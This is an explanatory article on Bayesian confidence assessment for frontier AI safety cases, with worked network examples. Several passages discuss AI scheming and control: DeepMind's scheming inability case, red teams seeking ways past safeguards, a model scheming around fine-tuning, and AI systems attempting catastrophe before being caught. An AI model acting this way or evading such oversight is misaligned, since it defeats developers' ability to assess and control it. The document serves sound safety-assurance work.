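# Bayesian safety cases for frontier AI, and how much of the argument regulators need to review

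## What is a safety case, and what does confidence in one mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" when the property may be something other than safety, such as security. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear sector in 1965. They have since spread to aviation, railways, offshore installations and self-driving cars. Traditionally, a company showed that its product was safe by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems thoroughly. With a safety case, the reader presumes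 that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise.

Researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the roughly equivalent legal terms as "frontier models" in California's law and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act.

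Older safety case practice fits AI awkwardly. Engineers can check a finished aircraft control system against its specification, but developers of large AI models mostly discover what a model can do after they have trained it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) centres on this difference. AI developers therefore rely heavily on tests of the finished model, which can miss things.

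### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: objectives (what would count as safe enough), arguments, evidence, and scope. Scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, and outside them the developer needs a new case. In their sketch of a case for an AI model, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software that users wrap around a model to extend what it can do. The case lapses once actual improvement reaches that amount.

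The argument itself has the shape of a tree. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drew one for cyberattacks, and cut down to three levels it runs like this:

- The top-level claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- Below it stand two sub-claims. The system would not make attackers any better at conventional cyberattacks, even with every safeguard switched off, and it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack.
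- Under the sub-claim about conventional attacks come specific, testable claims, for instance that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks in finding software vulnerabilities. The evidence is the record of that test.

Most steps from one level to the next use either decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, and it needs a further premise, called a side-claim, that the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be measured with one that can, and its side-claim is that what is measured resembles what matters. In the cyber example, a low score on test tasks is evidence about real attacks only if the tasks are representative of them. A "premise" is any claim, assumption or item of evidence on which the top-level claim rests.

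A defeater is a specific doubt which, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when an outside team reports that the model has found a serious flaw in a power station's control software. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, for example because the testers gave the model a broken tool. An undercutting defeater is a reason why sound evidence does not support the claim, such as the test puzzles having little in common with infrastructure software.

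Developers usually draw the tree as a diagram in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the three elements in its name. Each argument node explains why the subclaims or evidence below it support the claim above. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six elements: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications.

The choice of style matters less than whether the author fills in the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues complain that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. That evidence concerns monitoring after release, a plan for revising the case, and an emergency response. The complaint looks fair, because a reader of the template's diagram would have to work out the missing argument unaided. When Barrett and colleagues worked out a hypothetical version of the branch in full, they needed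 a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, which depended on a side-claim that each stage of the response follows the last without delay. They also included a defeater, which was that staff might not follow the emergency protocol under pressure.

### Inability and the other kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it will reliably behave well anyway. Deference arguments are for a more distant stage, when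 humans would rely on credible AI advisers to vouch for other AI systems.

The inability argument is the simplest and best understood, and it has a standard form. A red team, people whose job is to think like an adversary, lists the strategies by which a user or the AI system itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those strategies could do. Finally, the developer trains the model specifically to do the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails them.

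The conclusion follows only if three more things are true. The extra training must have brought out the best the model can do. The model must not acquire the ability later, while in use. And the red team must be roughly as good at finding strategies as the people and systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues single out this last condition as hard to justify, since no red team will find the best possible scaffolding for every task.

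Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review by an outside team, sets out the argument. The company argued that a model needs two capabilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is roughly the ability to understand and use facts about its own deployment and oversight. Tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of the two, which would be enough for the argument to hold.

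Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case, because DeepMind assumed that its own staff and systems would be overseeing the model. They also expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems, which have begun to show the abilities in question. A control argument has the same structure, except that the red team looks for ways past the safeguards, so the questions about proxy tasks and the red team's skill still apply.

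### Who writes it, who reviews it and what it decides

The developer writes the safety case because the developer has the information. A separate team inside the company or an outside body then reviews the case and passes it to whoever must decide, usually on whether to deploy. In the nuclear industry, the regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker, because it must approve the case before it grants a licence to build or operate a plant.

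Frontier AI companies have mostly kept all three roles in-house. Under the process that Google DeepMind (2025) announced for models with dangerous capabilities, the company develops a safety case, one of its own governance bodies reviews it, and the model goes to general release only if that body approves. However, the outside reviewers of the Gemini safety case could not establish whether it had informed the deployment decision or was only exploratory research.

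Feakins and colleagues have a deeper objection to this arrangement. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers have mostly treated it as a justification to produce just before release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Some developers are moving in this direction. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that companies produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs.

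### Risk in the claim, confidence in the claim

Many top-level claims state a probability, which is easy to confuse with the level of confidence in the claim. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of its software. Their top-level claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

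The 1 in 10,000 figure is a risk stated in the claim. Confidence is the probability, as a degree of belief, that the claim is true. The RobotCorp case gives no confidence figure and lists that gap among its unresolved defeaters. Suppose an assessor reads a finished version and is 95% confident in the claim.

It is tempting to hear this as a 5% chance of harm, but what has a 5% probability is that the claim is false, in other words that the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 or more. It might be 1 in 9,000, which would hardly matter, or it might be 1 in 10. Write *r* for the average chance of harm across the situations in which the claim is false. The assessor's overall chance of harm is then at most

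0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × *r*

and the answer depends heavily on *r*:

| Chance of harm if the claim is false (*r*) | Overall chance of harm, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 6,900 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 200 |
| Certain | about 1 in 20 |

Confidence of 95% amounts to a 5% chance of harm only in the bottom row, where a false claim means certain harm. But in every row except the top one, most of the overall risk comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. To judge how dangerous the system is, an assessor therefore has to consider how wrong the claim could be as well as how likely it is to be right.

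Barrett and colleagues (2025) compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day, and past records show that such predictions are right 95% of the time. That figure measures how reliable the forecasts are, but not how hard it will rain when one is wrong.

A developer can raise confidence in a safety claim by allowing for more risk in it. Few people would be very confident that a system poses no cyber risk, but it is easier to believe that the chance of a loss above some amount stays under some percentage. Writers on AI safety cases disagree about whether the claim should include a number. Buhl and colleagues include one in their sketch, defining unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Goemans and colleagues deliberately left numbers out because they thought nobody could evaluate such thresholds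 reliably and a figure would suggest more rigour than existed. Assessors still have to judge how confident they are in a claim without a number. They can be 60% or 99% sure that a deployment "poses acceptable risk", provided that somebody has said what acceptable means.

### How evidence changes confidence

Confidence before a piece of evidence arrives is the prior, and confidence afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. For a claim C and evidence E,

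P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

where P(C | E) means the probability of C given E.

In an example with invented numbers, an assessor is 60% confident before testing that a model cannot find software vulnerabilities as well as an apprentice can. The model then scores below the apprentice on a test. A model without the skill would score that low 90% of the time. The assessor estimates that a model with the skill would score that low 30% of the time, because the testers might prompt it badly or give it too few attempts. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 600 would lack the skill, and 540 of those would score low. The other 400 would have the skill, and 120 of them would score low. Of the 660 low scorers, 540 lack the skill, so the posterior is about 82%.

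Suppose the testers instead put real effort into capability elicitation, which means making a model show its best performance, so that a skilled model would score low only 5% of the time. The same low score then raises confidence from 60% to 540/560, or about 96%. The increase depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 3 for the careless test and 18 for the careful one. A reviewer who sees only the score, and not how the testers obtained it, cannot tell which posterior to believe.

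A high posterior can also make weak evidence look strong. If the assessor had begun at 95%, a worthless test would have left confidence at 95%. Barrett and colleagues therefore follow earlier work in judging evidence by the difference between prior and posterior. The careless test raised confidence by 22 percentage points and the careful one by 36.

### Too many premises, too little time

The arithmetic for one claim and one test takes a few lines, but real safety cases run to hundreds of statements, and small doubts add up. If a conclusion needs 100 independent premises to be true, and an assessor is 99% confident in each, confidence that they all hold is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Confidence is higher when several separate lines of argument support the same claim, but someone has to read the case to find out whether they do. The RobotCorp case, an unfinished exercise that still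 lacks most of its evidence, already lists 18 defeaters.

Reviewers seldom have enough time to read a full safety case. The outside review of the Gemini case took about four person-months and covered one model and one type of harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that pressure to release systems faster is reducing scrutiny, and that AI tools now make it easy to produce a case that looks coherent but that no human properly understands. A developer could reduce the reading by submitting a shorter argument. But a reviewer who has only the short version cannot see which premises the developer removed, and so cannot tell whether it deserves as much confidence as the full one.

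## How is a safety argument turned into a Bayesian network?

An assessor can calculate how much each premise adds to the conclusion by turning the argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain statements joined by arrows. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the statements that point to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, fault detection and intelligence analysis among their later uses. A network can represent how one event depends on another. For example, the later stages of a cyberattack can succeed only if the earlier ones do, but some simpler risk models treat the stages as nearly independent.

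### From claims to nodes and tables

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The top-level claim, S, is that the release poses acceptable risk. The developer argues that its list of threats is complete (C) and that either the model cannot materially help an attacker (A) or the safeguards stop misuse (B), or both. Its evidence for A is two tests for the dangerous capability, neither of which detected it. Converting this argument into a Bayesian network takes five steps.

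1. Turn every claim into a node that is either true or false. This forces the developer to define "acceptable" and "materially", because a vague claim has no probability.
2. Draw an arrow from each supporting claim to the claim it supports. Here A, B and C all point to S.
3. Give every node a table. If nothing points to a node, its table is a single number, the prior. S has three nodes pointing to it and so eight rows, one for each combination of true and false. In the three rows where C is true and at least one of A and B is true, S has probability 1. In the other five it has probability 0.
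4. Add a node for each test, and enter the result as an observation. The arrow runs from the claim to the test, because the model's abilities affect the result and not the other way round. The table gives the probability of a pass if A is true and the probability of a pass if A is false. After the tests, the assessor fixes both nodes at "pass".
5. Calculate. Software discards every combination of states that contradicts the observations, then finds the share of the remaining probability in which S is true.

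*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) turns the goals and solutions of a GSN diagram into nodes and leaves out the strategies, because they only describe the reasoning. Context elements become extra nodes that point to the claim. Critics object that a context is not a proposition, which is right for a definition of "attacker", since a definition is neither true nor false. But an assumption such as "users cannot download the model" needs a node because it can be false.

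Researchers have already built networks of this kind for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware attack, using scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, as observations. Its network calculates the probability that an attack succeeds rather than confidence in a safety claim, but the calculation works the same way. Observations can also be added after release. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a network for a self-parking car. Readings of conditions such as fog and lighting enter the network as the car drives and change the confidence in its obstacle detector.

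### Noisy-AND and noisy-OR

Tables double in length with every arrow. A claim with ten supporting claims has 1,024 rows, and nobody can fill those in thoughtfully. The safety engineers Hobbs and Lloyd published a shortcut in 2012, which Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, summarise. For each step of the argument, the assessor makes three kinds of choice:

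- The combinator is noisy-AND if the claim needs all of its supports, and noisy-OR if any one of them can carry it.
- Each support has a link weight, which measures its influence. Under noisy-AND, the weight is the share of belief in the claim that disappears if that support alone is false. Under noisy-OR, it is the belief that the support would create if it alone were true.
- Leakage covers whatever the supports leave out. Under noisy-AND, it is the probability that the claim is false even though every support is true. Under noisy-OR, it is the probability that the claim is true even though every support is false.

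Ten supports then require 12 choices instead of 1,024, though someone still has to justify the numbers. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the formulas. Write *x*ᵢ for confidence in the *i*th support, *v*ᵢ for its link weight, *k* for the leakage and ∏ for the product over all the supports:

noisy-OR: confidence = 1 − (1 − *k*) × ∏ (1 − *x*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)

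noisy-AND: confidence = (1 − *k*) × ∏ (1 − (1 − *x*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ)

They illustrate noisy-OR with a claim that an algorithm is correct. The developer has test results, which are 90% certain to be accurate but have a link weight of only 0.17, because no finite set of tests covers everything the algorithm might meet. The developer also has a mathematical proof with a link weight of 1, but confidence in it is only 50% because no expert has reviewed it. Without leakage, confidence in the claim is 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5), or about 58%. Making the test results completely certain would raise that by less than one percentage point. If a review raised confidence in the proof to 90%, confidence in the claim would reach about 92%, so the developer should have the proof reviewed.

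In the noisy-AND example, the main claim is that the developer has dealt with a system's hazards. It depends on two supporting claims: that the developer found all the hazards, and that each one has a remedy. With leakage of 0.1, even someone certain of both supporting claims would be only 90% confident in the main claim.

Under noisy-OR, leakage adds confidence that nothing in the safety case supports, so it deserves suspicion. Guiochet and colleagues set it to zero, reasoning that an assessor with no confidence in any of the evidence should have none in the claim. That seems the right default.

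BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical machines, prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016 and wrote each argument twice (Hobbs, 2019, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*). It wrote one version in GSN for outside auditors, who expected that format, and the other as a Bayesian network for its own safety engineers, whom it had to convince that the argument was valid.

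QNX dropped the Bayesian network for its 2018 certification. Its engineers instead listed every doubt they could think of and tried to eliminate each one, and they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check with every change submitted for review. They had always said yes when asked whether they followed this process, but when asked whether they could think of an exception, some admitted that they did not always repeat the check after a reviewer sent the code back for changes.

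Hobbs credits the new way of asking, so the episode is weak evidence against networks themselves. It does show their main limit, which is that a network's calculations include only the doubts that someone has entered.

### What an argument tree leaves out

An assessor who has only the tree cannot fill in the tables. According to Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, GSN leaves it to expert judgement whether a claim needs all of its supports or any one of them, and whether the supports depend on each other. Those judgements can matter more than the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, take a claim with three sub-claims, in which confidence is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and combine them in several ways:

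| How the sub-claims support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and they may depend on each other in any way | at least 0.55 |
| All are necessary, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Any one is enough, but the doubts overlap completely | 0.9 |
| Any one is enough, and the doubts are independent | 0.997 |

The same diagram with the same three numbers is compatible with every row. Barrett and colleagues applied the rules in the first two rows to their cyber misuse case. Bloomfield and Rushby used both rules in their own earlier method but no longer recommend them for general use, because confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the shape of the argument.

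A tree also cannot represent a shared assumption, a premise on which several pieces of evidence depend, because its branches never rejoin after they split. Hobbs and colleagues took up the problem in response to a real case in which engineers discovered, after the safety case had been issued, that one piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that used it, across many branches of the argument.

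To look for such weak points in advance, they wrote a trial safety case with 105 nodes for a train control system and labelled each item of evidence with the people and equipment involved. Their program flagged that one reviewer, "Jane Green", had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all of the other verification reports. When the program treated all of her approvals as doubtful, confidence in the top-level claim fell by 68%. In a Bayesian network, "Jane Green's reviews are sound" would be a node with an arrow to each report she approved.

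*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes the same criticism of the trees engineers use to trace accidents, which handle shared causes poorly. It proposes keeping the trees as fragments of a larger network.

Bayes' rule also requires the probability that the system would have passed a test even if the claim were false. A line in a tree records only that the test supports the claim, so Herd and colleagues attach two values to every link, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false.

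Ordinary software testing shows how much can affect that second value. Testers call their method of deciding whether a program's output is right an oracle. An argument tree by Bloomfield and Rushby simply assumes that "the oracle is correct". Their network includes the specification that programmers and testers share. A mistake in that specification makes both a faulty program and a faulty oracle more likely, and a faulty oracle lets more bad programs through.

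Bloomfield and Rushby report that a faulty program would pass 33% of the time. In their tables, a faulty program passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one, so the overall rate can't exceed 30%. The tables imply a rate of about 14%, which is still nearly three times the 5% an assessor would use if they assumed the oracle was correct. The error is easy to find because Bloomfield and Rushby published the tables along with the result.

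Since a tree contains neither ingredient, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is "no automatic way" to derive a network from it. They criticise an earlier automated method because the network it produced had the same shape as the tree. Its users got the complexity of a network without a model of how the sub-claims depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simpler calculations for most of an argument and a hand-built network only where the dependencies are complicated.

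A modeller can also leave out some dependencies on purpose. In the ransomware network, an attack is assumed to succeed only if every stage succeeds. This simplifies the tables, but the network cannot be used to calculate the probability of success at one stage given success at another. Its builders accepted this limitation because they wanted only the overall probability.

### A proposal for whole AI systems

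Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI developers could calculate the risk of a whole deployment in this way. The developer would draw the safety case in GSN and estimate the probability that each claim is valid. It would then combine the estimates up the tree with two rules:

P(X and Y) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

P(X or Y) = 1 − [1 − P(X | not Y)] × [1 − P(Y)]

The result is a Bayesian network, and engineers have evaluated safety cases for some NASA spacecraft as networks. The aim is to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

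Both rules are exact, even when X and Y depend on each other, because each contains a conditional probability. But a developer who writes one number beside each claim has not supplied those conditional probabilities. For the claim that either the safeguards stop misuse or the model cannot help an attacker, the second rule needs the probability that the safeguards work given that the model *can* help an attacker. This may well be lower than the overall probability that they work, since a model good enough to help with an attack may also be good enough to help its user get around the safeguards. The proposal needs these conditional probabilities, and nodes for shared assumptions, to produce a Bayesian network rather than a tree with numbers on it.

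Clymer and colleagues do warn against assuming independence. A naive model gives each of *n* AI systems the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10,000 systems and a chance of 1 in 10,000 for each, that is 63%. The figure ignores what the developer would do after catching a failed attempt. If it would shut everything down, what matters is whether some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one, and for independent attempts that probability is

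P(success) / [P(caught) + P(success)]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of being caught, the chance of succeeding before being caught is about 5%, provided that anyone tries at all. This second model can instead underestimate the risk, because an AI system whose attempt fails unnoticed may learn from it and do better next time. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

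### A worked example

To complete the network for the cyber example, the assessor has to add a shared assumption. Both tests depend on capability elicitation, and if the testers did it badly, a dangerous model could pass both. Call the premise that elicitation was adequate H, and draw an arrow from it to each test. With invented numbers, the network is as follows:

| Node | Statement | Probability |
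|---|---|---|
| S | The release poses acceptable risk | True if C is true and at least one of A and B is true; otherwise false |
| A | The model cannot materially help an attacker | 0.5 before the tests |
| B | The safeguards stop misuse | 0.8, after its own evidence |
| C | The list of threats is complete | 0.97 |
| H | Capability elicitation was adequate | 0.9 before the tests |
| E1, E2 | The test finds no dangerous capability (a "pass") | Depends on A and H |

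A, B, C and H are independent before the tests. Each test has the same table:

| | Chance of a pass if A is true | Chance of a pass if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| H holds | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| H fails | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A dangerous model passes the test only one time in ten if elicitation is adequate. If elicitation is poor, it passes as often as a harmless model, so the result doesn't help tell whether the model is dangerous. Once A and H are known, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of passing the other.

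The model passes the first test. If A is true, the chance of that was 0.95. If A is false, the assessor has to average over the two possibilities for H:

P(pass | not A) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185

A started at 0.5, so the priors cancel in Bayes' rule:

P(A | one pass) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.185) = 0.837

Then the model passes the second test as well. There are four combinations of A and H, and for each one the assessor multiplies its prior probability by the chance of two passes:

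| A | H | Prior | Chance of two passes | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Holds | 0.45 | 0.9025 | 0.4061 | 0.811 |
| True | Fails | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0451 | 0.090 |
| False | Holds | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.009 |
| False | Fails | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0451 | 0.090 |

The products add up to 0.5009, and the last column shows each product divided by that total. Adding the two rows in which A is true gives 0.901, the new confidence in A. Adding the two in which H holds gives 0.82.

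Belief in H has fallen from 0.9 to 0.82, even though the model passed both tests. Good elicitation would probably have exposed a dangerous model, whereas poor elicitation makes a pass likely whatever the model can do. Two passes are therefore somewhat more probable if the elicitation was poor, so they are mild evidence that it was.

An assessor who overlooked H would treat the tests as independent. A single test gives a dangerous model a 0.185 chance of passing, so the assessor would put the chance of its passing both at 0.185 × 0.185, or about 0.034. Confidence in A would then come out as

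0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.034) = 0.963

The correct chance that a dangerous model passes both tests is 0.099, nearly three times as high. If such a model has passed the first test, there is about an even chance that the elicitation was poor, and the same weakness would also let it pass the second. Its chance of passing the second test is therefore 0.54, not 0.185. The first pass has a likelihood ratio of 5.1 and the second only 1.8, so an assessor who multiplies 5.1 by 5.1 counts much of the same evidence twice.

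Confidence in the top-level claim follows from the rule for S. Nothing in the network connects A, B and C to one another, so the assessor can multiply:

P(S) = P(C) × [1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))] = 0.97 × [1 − 0.099 × 0.2] = 0.951

P(S) was 0.873 before the tests and 0.938 after one pass. Double counting would have given 0.963, which is coincidentally also the mistaken figure for A. The error looks small at the top of the argument because the safeguards would often stop misuse even if A were false. But it would still understate the remaining doubt about S by a quarter, giving 0.037 instead of 0.049.

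More tests of the same kind would hardly help. However many the model passed, P(A) could not exceed 0.909 and P(S) could not exceed 0.952, because elicitation would be poor for one dangerous model in ten, and that model would pass these tests as often as a harmless one. It would help more if the developer had someone check the elicitation. If the check left no doubt that H was true, the two existing passes would put P(A) at 0.989 and P(S) at 0.968.

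## Where do the probabilities come from, and how far can they be trusted?

The cyber network gave a confidence of 0.951, but its inputs were invented. A developer with a real model would have to fill in the same tables from test statistics, records of past incidents and expert judgement. Experts supply most of the numbers because tests and records cover too little of a safety case.

### Tests, incident records and experts

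Suppose a model fails all 50 of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. If its true success rate were 6%, it would fail all 50 less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 6%. But that estimate applies only to these tasks, prompts and tools. Someone still has to judge whether the testers got the best out of the model, and whether a model that fails the tasks would also fail to help a real attacker.

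Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a "measured claim", which states what the evidence is, from a "useful claim", which states what the evidence means for the system's safety. The measured claim can be almost certain. For example, Barrett and colleagues give a probability of 1 to the claim that a model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice, because it follows directly from a checked test record. Nearly all the doubt lies in the step from the measured claim to the useful claim, and running the same tasks another 50 times would not reduce that doubt.

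Incident records are most useful for parts that have failed many times. In some industries, engineers can look up how often a given component breaks. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA review of twelve methods, found no comparable data on how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim.

AI developers also face the problem that some incidents they worry about have never happened. In their hypothetical branch on novel cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues start from the claim that no novel attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of losses within seven days of its detection. They infer that a novel attack using AI would not cause such losses either. This inference needs a side-claim that attacks using AI will resemble earlier ones, and developers cannot get the probability of that side-claim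 from records of earlier attacks. Those records may also be incomplete, since victims can keep serious attacks secret.

The remaining source is expert judgement, which is often collected with the Delphi method. Experts give their estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

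The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the published cyber template. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the concern that evaluators under pressure might bias the choice of tasks. It put the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was only four to seven percentage points.

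Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Fifty copies of one model have the same training data and probably the same blind spots, so the model itself is a shared assumption. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method which always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable and would measure nothing. The forecasting test is better evidence, though a developer may never learn whether a given defeater was true. Human experts may decline to give point estimates, as the outside reviewers of the Gemini case did.

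### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method for building and assessing safety cases, which Barrett and colleagues later applied to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking experts how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. People often find it easier to estimate the chance of a concrete observation given a claim than the chance of the claim given the observation.

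The assessor then compares the two probabilities. One measure of the weight of evidence, which goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Another, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The score runs from −1 for evidence that rules the claim out to 1 for evidence that proves it, with 0 for worthless evidence. In the earlier apprentice example, the careless test (probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3) scores 0.5, and the careful test (0.9 and 0.05) scores 0.89.

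The comparison helps identify evidence that sounds relevant but would have turned up even if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle that engineers have checked extensively against the previous version of a system. The requirements have changed a little since then, and an oracle that is wrong for the new requirements could have done just as well on the old version. Without further evidence, the results of those checks are equally probable whether or not the oracle is sound for the new version, so they don't support the claim that it is. The tests in the cyber network have the same defect if elicitation was poor.

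For a second piece of evidence, the question is how much it adds to the first:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

A second result adds the most support for a claim when, given the first result, it would be unlikely unless the claim were true. The second pass in the cyber network added less than the first because, after the first pass, a second was already 88% likely, compared with 95% if the model was harmless.

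In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby thought assessors would benefit from rating the probabilities as low, medium or high, and from trying a range of values to see what changed. They did not advocate using numbers for most cases. Barrett and colleagues note that the method sets no threshold for how much weight is enough, so each developer must choose one.

Assessors also calculate probabilities last in this method. They first check that each step is deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In the cyber example, the step to the top-level claim is deductive only because the premises include the claim that the threat list is complete. Reviewers then search for defeaters. The developer must refute each one, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or openly accept it as a minor residual doubt. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it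 affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, whatever their calculated probabilities.

This order makes sense because calculating probabilities cannot fix a flawed argument and can easily hide its flaws. If a step relies on an unstated premise, the calculation treats that premise as certain. Stating the premise lets the assessor include doubt about it in the calculation, though it does not make the premise more likely to be true.

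### Why high confidence is hard to reach

Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for one small part of the cyber misuse case: the claim that the developer could detect a novel attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. They chose hypothetical values for the probability of each supporting claim given its evidence, and for each side-claim that the evidence is relevant:

| Supporting claim | Probability given its evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
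|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case failing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

There is one more side-claim, with a confidence of 0.8, that no time passes between the stages. If all the inputs are independent, the assessor can multiply them:

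0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17

The more cautious rule adds up the doubts instead, and gives a lower limit on confidence that holds no matter how the inputs depend on one another. The seven doubts here add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is zero.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in this one claim. An assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs, under either rule, or about 99.95% in each if there were 100 inputs. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about what people will do, such as whether executives will shut down a profitable system.

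They also suspected that the method was partly to blame, since the same team and budget might affect all three stages. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that multiplication is exactly right here. The developer has five days to update the safety case after detecting an attack, so the estimate for the update assumes that detection succeeded, and the estimate for shutdown assumes that both earlier stages did. If so, the low result comes from the inputs. These are hypothetical, but a 60% chance of detecting every novel attack within a day does not look too low, given that some attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks.

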